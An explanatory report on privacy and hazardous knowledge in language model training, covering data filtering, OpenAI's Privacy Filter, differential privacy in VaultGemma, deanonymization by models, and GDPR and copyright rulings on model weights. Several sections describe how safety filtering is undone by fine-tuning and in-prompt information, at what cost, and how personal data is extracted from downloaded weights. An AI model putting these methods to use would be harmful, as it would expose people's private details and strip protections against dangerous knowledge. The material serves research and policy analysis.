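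Removing duplicates helps because models memorize repeated text much more easily, as the Enron experiments showed. But a program that compares whole documents would keep all 40 of Wren's messages, since each says something different above the same signature. To catch the signature, the developer would have to look for passages repeated across documents. Even that would do little about hazardous content, because a model can learn the same chemistry from many differently worded textbooks.

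### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

Masking replaces a personal detail with a label and keeps the text around it. On April 22, 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight masking model small enough to run on a laptop. OpenAI used a tool of the same name to mask its training data in 2025, and says it uses a fine-tuned version of the released model in its own privacy work.

Privacy Filter uses the text on both sides of each token to assign the token to one of eight categories or to none. The categories are names of private individuals (including usernames), phone numbers, email addresses, street addresses, identifying dates such as birthdays, private web or IP addresses, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. A second step makes neighbouring labels consistent, so the filter is less likely to mask only half of a phone number.

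In the model card, OpenAI (2026) reports results on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic test set in six languages. The filter caught 98.0% of the tokens that belonged to personal details (its recall), and 94.0% of the tokens it masked were correct (its precision). OpenAI then rescored the filter without counting as errors about 10,000 cases in which it had found a real detail that the test set had not labeled. This raised precision to 96.8% and left recall almost unchanged, at 98.1%.

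A filter with 98% recall misses 2% of the personal details in a training corpus. If the corpus contains a billion of them, 20 million remain after filtering.

Recall also varies greatly with the type of detail and the words near it, such as "my home landline number". OpenAI tested this on about 1,200 short English examples of each kind.

| Detail | Caught with no clue | Caught with the clue after it | Caught with the clue before it |
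|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 96.2% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Phone numbers | 31.8% | 57.4% | 91.9% |
| Street addresses | 21.4% | 36.8% | 41.4% |
| All eight categories | 58.4% | 70.5% | 86.3% |

At these rates, the filter would miss 81 million of a billion phone numbers that follow a clue, and 682 million of a billion that don't. The filter also did worse in languages outside the main test set. When a clue came first, it caught 95.6% of details in English but 71.5% in Turkish. When people spelled out digits as words, it caught 67.4%.

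Wren's risk depends on whether the filter's mistakes are independent. If the filter had a separate 2% chance of missing each of her 40 signatures, there would be a 55% chance (1 − 0.98^40) that at least one would survive. Usually only one or two would, and a model probably wouldn't memorize so few. But her signature looks the same every time, so the filter may miss all 40 if it misses one.

OpenAI warns that the filter does not guarantee anonymity or legal compliance, and recommends human review for sensitive records. The filter can also mask too much. On a dataset of legal and medical questions with a different definition of personal data, only 41% of the tokens it masked fit that definition. Fine-tuning the filter on a tenth of the dataset's training examples raised the figure to 96%.

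### Filtering out hazardous documents

Masking works for a phone number because the rest of the document is harmless. Developers usually remove whole documents to keep a model from learning about a hazardous subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this approach by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

The researchers first had another model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to biological weapons. A program then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. In the strict version, the researchers removed every match, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. In a milder version, a classifier rechecked the matches in the final phase and restored the harmless ones, which roughly halved the share removed from that phase. The filtering took less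 than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions. When the researchers scored each answer separately instead of letting the models compare the options, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Filtering did not measurably lower their scores on tests of common sense, reading and other academic subjects.

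O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on the hazardous-biology documents. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid those safeguards, but the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge after it.

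The filtered models could still use hazardous information in a prompt. They answered well when the researchers included a paper's abstract with each question. A search tool could supply the same text. Adding a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activations on chosen topics, mostly prevented the models from using information supplied this way. No model withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

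The developer of a hosted model could make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training one filtered model and letting only trusted users connect it to a database of the knowledge that was filtered out. A jailbreak of the public version would then reveal much less.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a smaller effect when they removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's small advantage over guessing. The classifier that scored best on invented test documents did not do as well on real training data, and adding it as a second check slightly raised the model's score on hazardous questions.

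### How much it costs to undo a filter

Follow-up work in 2026 made the filters more precise and reduced the resources that attacks require. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. An article about indoor farming may contain one sentence about *E. coli*, and their method hides that sentence and keeps the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models.

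Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them against the model during training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent, the unlearning method that makes a chosen text less likely. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to bring each 1-billion-parameter model to the level of an unfiltered one:

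| Safeguard | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training (DETER) | 2,090,000 |

Undoing DETER took about 2 million tokens of text, about 20 times as much as undoing document filtering, but DETER also did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology. Two million tokens is still only about 20 novels' worth, or 0.01% of the model's training data. These counts are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the models were smaller and the researchers measured prediction of medical text instead of exam answers.

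Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that such an attack could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing. They also trained protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of sentences, without any viral proteins. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses but stayed about as good on other proteins. Fine-tuning it on the missing proteins restored its language modelling performance for $47 to $79. Restoring the other ability they priced cost less.

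Both estimates assume that the attacker has the right data, and getting it is probably the larger obstacle for language models. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's documents and questions, which are only a fairly harmless proxy, cost more than $200,000 to produce. An attacker who can gather hundreds of millions of tokens of truly dangerous text already has much of what the model would provide. But virus researchers routinely share protein sequences, so filtering protects protein models less.

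Fine-tuning of this kind is pointless for personal data. An attacker would already need to know Wren's number to teach it to a filtered model, and fine-tuning on other people's numbers wouldn't reveal it. Filtering the training data is therefore a more durable protection for arbitrary personal details than for hazardous knowledge, as long as the developer finds every copy of them.

### Differential privacy

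Differential privacy protects details without requiring the developer to find them. It limits how much any one record can affect the finished model, whatever the record contains. A training method M is *(ε, δ)-differentially private* if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The second number, δ (delta), is a small extra probability that the method allows beyond the main limit. The guarantee covers the model itself and anything an attacker computes from it, so it still holds if people download the weights, fine-tune them or invent new attacks.

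Suppose one record contains Wren's phone number, and an attacker who knows her area code has to guess the other seven digits. Without the record, the attacker's chance is one in ten million. With ε = 2, including the record can raise that chance to at most e² (about 7.4) times its original value, plus δ. Ignoring δ, that is still less than one in a million.

The usual way to train such a model is called DP-SGD. At each step, it does the following:

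1. It calculates separately how each record in a batch would change the weights.
2. It shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, so no record can have an unusually large effect.
3. It adds random noise to the combined change and updates the weights.

The noise hides the contribution of a single record but not a pattern that appears in thousands of records. Large batches help because the same amount of noise is smaller relative to the combined signal.

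### VaultGemma

In 2025 Google trained VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters, entirely with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google trained the model on the 13-trillion-token dataset used for an earlier model, Gemma 2, with about 518,000 records in each batch.

In this guarantee, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. A sequence may hold several short documents or part of a long one. If Wren's number is in ten sequences, removing each one can change the probability of any result by a factor of up to e². Removing all ten can change it by a factor of up to (e²)^10 = e^20, so her bound is ε = 20.

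| Sequences with her number | Her bound on ε | Largest increase, e^ε | Limit on the chance of guessing seven digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 times | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 3 | 6 | 403 times | 1 in 25,000 |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million times | 12% |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million times | None |

In the last row, multiplying one in ten million by 485 million gives more than 1, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. Even a single web page can fall in the third row, because Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record.

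These are worst-case limits, and the true leakage may be far smaller. Sinha and colleagues ran the usual 50-token test on about a million training passages and found that the model reproduced none of them, even approximately. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorized some training text. A guarantee for each person would be more useful to Wren, but to provide one, Google would have to identify every text that mentions her, including those written by other people.

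Training with differential privacy lowers performance a lot. The table compares VaultGemma with a similar-sized Gemma model trained without differential privacy and with GPT-2, from 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
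| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate the gap at roughly five years of progress. The trivia score fell most, which is unsurprising because the method hides rare facts along with rare phone numbers.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that models trained this way made more false statements, rather than simply leaving out the facts they failed to learn. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on new Wikipedia articles and asked it to write about the same subjects. For articles about AI, an automated check found support for 37.7% of its claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after private fine-tuning with ε = 8. The original model, which had never trained on the articles, scored 32.9%. A fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it. VaultGemma was also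 less accurate than the ordinary Gemma models. If someone asks such a model for Wren's number, it may make up one that belongs to somebody else.

### What a model can find or work out

Even a model that had learned nothing about Wren in training could find her number by searching the web, which is apparently how ChatGPT found Novak's in an old records request. A model with search can also identify people who write under pseudonyms. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and had an AI agent search the web for the person.

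The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each search cost $1 to $4. These users had never tried to hide, so people who guard their identity should be harder to find. In a second test, the agent used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. It correctly identified nine of 33 scientists, although the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

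Models can work out some personal details from the text they are given, even when those details aren't stated anywhere. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that models could infer personal attributes from what people wrote, and that neither anonymizing the text nor training the models to behave safely protected the writers effectively. Removing data about a writer from the training set wouldn't prevent this, since the model needs only general knowledge of how people write and live.

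Recognising an author without a web search depends on both the new text and what the model learned in training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 one text at a time, with no search tool or list of candidate authors. It named the writers of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference, none of which had been public. It also gave the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

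The model can identify a writer only if it has learned from their other work. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the author for 92% of stories by writers it rated as very familiar, but for none of the 91 stories by unknown writers. The conference reviewers had probably published many papers, which made them unusually easy to identify. Someone like Wren, whose only public writing is 40 messages to a choir, would be much harder to identify.

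A developer could weaken this ability by masking authors' names and usernames in the training data. Privacy Filter treats the usernames of private individuals as personal data but is meant to keep public names. A model that didn't know who wrote which novel would be of little use to a literature student. Desai and colleagues found few defences for existing models. The models rarely refused to name an author, and rewriting a text with AI before posting it helped only partly. Deleting old posts does not remove them from the weights.

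## How data protection and copyright law treat access

If Clara Wren lives in the European Union, the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives her rights over her phone number. The GDPR clearly covers the choir archive in the training data. Whether it also covers the model's weights depends on how easily someone could extract personal data from them, which depends partly on who has access.

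### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The board replied that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that the answer depends on the model.

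A model designed to give out personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. When assessing this, authorities must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else.

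The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant", but the likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average isn't enough. GPT-J revealed only about 0.4% of the Enron email addresses in its training data, but would presumably still fail this test.

Paragraph 41 of the opinion lists the factors that determine which means are reasonably likely to be used: the training data and method, the context in which the developer releases the model, any other information an attacker may have, the time and money needed to get it, and the available technology. A footnote gives limits on access and legal safeguards as examples of context. Paragraphs 42 and 43 extend the assessment to people who were never supposed to have the model, such as those who downloaded LLaMA after the 2023 leak. Under paragraph 44, authorities should also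 consider direct access to the model, and under paragraph 45 they should check that the developer's protective measures work. Paragraph 46 allows them to reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only a company's employees can use.

Paragraphs 44 and 46 seem to conflict at first, but the most natural reading is that authorities should ask how likely an attacker is to get direct access to the weights. If they always assumed that an attacker had the weights, limits on access would make no difference. Direct access is certain for a model that anyone can download, whereas for a hosted model it would take a theft, a leak or a dishonest employee.

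### One model released in two ways

Suppose a model has memorized Wren's number and gives it in one of every million answers to a particular prompt. The developer first offers the model through an API to 50 employees of one company, who see no log probabilities and can send 1,000 prompts each. Even if they all sent only that prompt, there would be only a 5% chance of the number appearing. They would also have to recognise it among 50,000 answers, so an authority might well call the risk insignificant.

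The developer then publishes the same weights. Anyone who knows Wren's area code can use them to score every possible number. If her number clearly stands out, an authority could hardly call the likelihood insignificant.

The restricted release helps the customer more than the developer. The developer has the weights in both cases and could run the same search on its own servers, and the EDPB also considers the means available to the developer.

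The French data protection authority, CNIL, assesses a model separately from the system built around it. It announced its guidance in July 2025 (CNIL, 2025), and *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) sets out the method. Even if a model is not anonymous, using a system that contains it may fall outside the GDPR if the likelihood of extracting personal data through the system is insignificant. The system must prevent all users, including malicious ones, from accessing or recovering the model itself, and the provider must always test the system with attacks. CNIL warns that restricting access lowers the likelihood of extraction but does not automatically make it insignificant, and that contracts can't replace technical protection.

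For Wren's number, the likely results are as follows.

| | Restricted API | Download |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Probably has to treat the weights as personal data | Has to treat the weights as personal data |
| A company using the model | May be outside the GDPR as far as the weights are concerned, if the system resists attacks | Has to assess the weights itself, or build a secure system around them |
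| Erasure | A new model or a filter can protect her from all users | A new version protects her only from people who switch to it |

### What the developer and its customers must do

A developer needs a legal basis to use weights that contain personal data. AI companies often rely on *legitimate interest*, which requires that the company has a lawful and clearly defined purpose, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. Filters can help meet the last condition. For a model passed to another company, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) mentions filters and access limits that the recipient can't get around. A developer can't guarantee that these will hold for downloaded weights.

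A developer that claims its model is anonymous must be able to prove it. If its documents don't convince the authority, the developer may have broken the GDPR's rules on accountability. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks in that test. If a later attack extracts personal data, CNIL may treat the extraction as a data breach, which the developer may have to report within 72 hours. The developer isn't necessarily at fault if it tested properly and nobody could have foreseen the attack, but in serious cases CNIL may still require it to retrain or remove the model.

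A music school that downloads the weights and uses them in a chatbot for parents is responsible for its own use of any personal data in them. The EDPB expects the school to consider where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found that the developer broke the law. The greater the risk to people in the training data, the more thorough this check should be. If the developer trained the model unlawfully and the weights still contain personal data, that counts against the school when it claims a legitimate interest. If the model is truly anonymous, the unlawful training does not affect the school's use of it.

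A school of this size can't examine a large model's training data, so it would probably rely on the developer's documents and search for rulings. A hobbyist who runs the model at home has even less to do, since the GDPR doesn't cover purely personal activities.

### The right to erasure

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can have their personal data erased in certain cases, for example if a company processed it unlawfully. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) applies this to models. If a model is not anonymous, people have rights over the model as well as its training data. CNIL thinks large language models are generally not anonymous.

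If the developer replies that it can't find Wren's data among billions of weights, CNIL recommends that it tell her what information would help, such as the prompts that produce her number. If the developer can't rule out that the model memorized her data, it should say so.

A company normally has one month to respond to a request, and can take two more if the request is complex. CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy and accepts that a developer may handle requests in batches. If retraining would take too long or cost too much, CNIL would let the developer suppress the information by filtering the system's outputs instead of removing it from the model, as long as users can't get around the filter.

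CNIL weighs the harm to the person against the cost to the company. In one of its examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a language model that correctly describes their public role. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining is expensive. In another, a model for insurance companies reveals how much a customer received for a claim, and its developer must in principle offer a solution. Wren's case is closer to the insurance customer's, and a filter for her number would be cheap, so the developer would find it hard to justify doing nothing.

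CNIL prefers filters that detect personal data in general over a list of people who have complained, and warns that such a list could make membership inference easier.

For a downloaded model, the law relies more on cooperation. Article 19 requires a company that erases data to tell everyone who received it, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. CNIL suggests keeping a record of downloads, requiring users by contract to switch to updated versions, and encouraging them to delete old ones. A filter is unlikely to meet CNIL's condition for a downloaded model, because anyone with a copy can remove the filter.

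### Hamburg's view that weights contain no personal data

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority took a very different view. Its paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) argued that a language model does not store personal data, so merely keeping a copy of the model falls outside the GDPR.

A typical tokenizer splits the name "Mia Müller" into four tokens, "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns how likely one token is to follow another, and Hamburg argues that neither the tokens nor these relationships are information about a particular person. EU courts have treated vehicle identification numbers and exam answers as personal data, but those refer to a specific car or candidate.

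The fact that tokens mean nothing separately does not show that a model contains no personal data. The digits of a phone number also mean nothing separately. If a model reliably completes "Clara Wren, mobile:" with the right seven digits, the relationships between its tokens contain the number, however the developer encoded them. The EDPB takes this view and says personal data may be "absorbed" in a model's parameters.

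Hamburg also argued that extraction attacks may take too much effort to count as reasonable means, and may be illegal in Germany. It pointed out that the $200 spent on attacking ChatGPT in 2023 paid only for queries, not for the researchers' expertise or the nine terabytes of text they used to check the results. That is a fair point about the effort the research took, but someone who wants to call Wren doesn't need that text to check her number, because they can dial it.

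Hamburg's approach would treat the two releases of the model almost the same. Wren could ask a chatbot's operator to correct or erase personal data in its inputs and outputs, whether the operator used an API or a download, but would have no rights over the weights. Hamburg holds only the developer responsible for unlawful training, so the music school would not have to worry about it. Hamburg still advises organisations that run a model to use filters against extraction.

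Another German authority, Baden-Wuerttemberg's, took a view closer to the EDPB's. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, it said in October 2024 that numbers used to encode data can identify a person, and that providers must assess whether outsiders could obtain personal data as output. The EDPB's opinion doesn't bind courts, but the EDPB expects national authorities to take the "utmost account" of it.

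### A proposal to redefine personal data

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information that could identify someone would no longer necessarily have been personal data for every organisation that held it. The same weights might have been personal data for a developer that could extract names from them, but not for a customer that couldn't. Access would have mattered even more, though the change would hardly have affected cases where a model outputs a number next to Wren's full name.

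The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor opposed the change. On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed to keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes that someone with the key can reverse. The European Parliament is expected to agree its position in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The Council and Parliament must then negotiate a final text, and the existing definition applies until that text takes effect.

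The Council's text would also make it easier to use personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest. In *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026), the campaign group noyb objects that companies would automatically have an overriding interest. Rudl describes the change more cautiously, as permission to train when doing so is in a company's legitimate interest. Both note that people would keep the right to object. Such a rule could make training on Wren's messages lawful, but it would not make the resulting weights anonymous.

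### Two courts on whether weights contain copies

Courts have considered a similar question in copyright cases. Two rulings in November 2025, a week apart, came to opposite conclusions.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered Stable Diffusion, an image generator with downloadable weights. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the country. This argument depended on the type of access, because downloading a model brings a copy of its weights into the UK, while using it on a foreign server does not.

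The judge accepted that an intangible object such as a model could be an infringing copy, but ruled on November 4 that Stable Diffusion wasn't one because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's works. Getty had argued that making the model would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the UK, not that the weights stored or reproduced its works. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this issue.

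In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German organisation that collects royalties for songwriters sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had produced in response to simple prompts. On November 11 the Munich Regional Court ruled that the model's weights contained the lyrics, and that this memorization was itself a form of copying. The court found that an exception for text and data mining did not apply, because it allows copies for analysing works, whereas the model had retained the works themselves. It also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI could appeal the judgment to a higher court in Munich.

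The rulings differ partly because the courts had different evidence. The Munich court had outputs that matched the lyrics too closely to be a coincidence, while no one claimed before the London court that Getty's photographs could be recovered from the weights. A British court might have decided differently if it had evidence like the near-complete copy of *Harry Potter* recovered from Llama 3.1 70B.

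The Munich court ruled on the subject again in July 2026, when GEMA won on most points against Suno, which sells an AI music generator (Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Münchner Gericht schützt Musiker gegen KI-Nutzung*). According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards some of the original but still contains the song. It found that memorizing the songs and offering the model to the public were separate infringements.

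### Why a copyright ruling does not settle the privacy question

Copyright protects how an author expresses something, and data protection law covers information about people. Wren's phone number is personal data, but copyright doesn't protect it. Song lyrics may be protected by copyright without containing any information about a living person.

A model can also reveal personal data without copying any text. The *Hubble* models could still supply people's details after training on paraphrased biographies, and a court looking for copies of the original wording might find none. ChatGPT's false claim that Brian Hood had been found guilty of bribery was also personal data because it was about him, although ChatGPT had not copied it from any document.

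A use that copyright law allows may still breach data protection law. If the choir had sold its archive to the developer with every singer's permission to copy the messages, the developer would have no copyright problem, but it would still need a legal basis for using the phone numbers. The Munich rulings weaken Hamburg's argument about tokens, since the court found that a text can be present in a model that stores only numbers. But authorities would still have to assess, for each model, whether someone could extract a particular person's data by reasonable means.

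### US law and orders to delete models

American privacy law relies more on state laws and rules for particular industries than on a single statute. Since 2025, California's privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. But the law excludes much publicly available information, which may include a phone number in a public mailing list.

US copyright law allows copying that is fair use, so a developer may win even if its model's weights contain copies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* in June 2025, a federal judge assumed that the company's models retained compressed copies of books and still ruled that training them was fair use. The authors had not complained about the models' outputs, and the judge did not excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated books.

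Regulators have ordered companies to delete models because of how the companies obtained or used the training data, not because the models had learned personal details such as phone numbers. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built from its users' pictures, because the company had misled users about how it used the pictures. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a customer scoring model built with data it had received without proper consent.

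European authorities have similar powers. The EDPB says that after unlawful training they may fine the developer, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, they may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if this is proportionate. They can consider the cost, the amount of personal data and whether retraining would solve the problem.

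In the best-known European action against a chatbot, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI in March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy, then restored it about a month later after adding privacy notices, age checks and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The authority did not require OpenAI to retrain the model.
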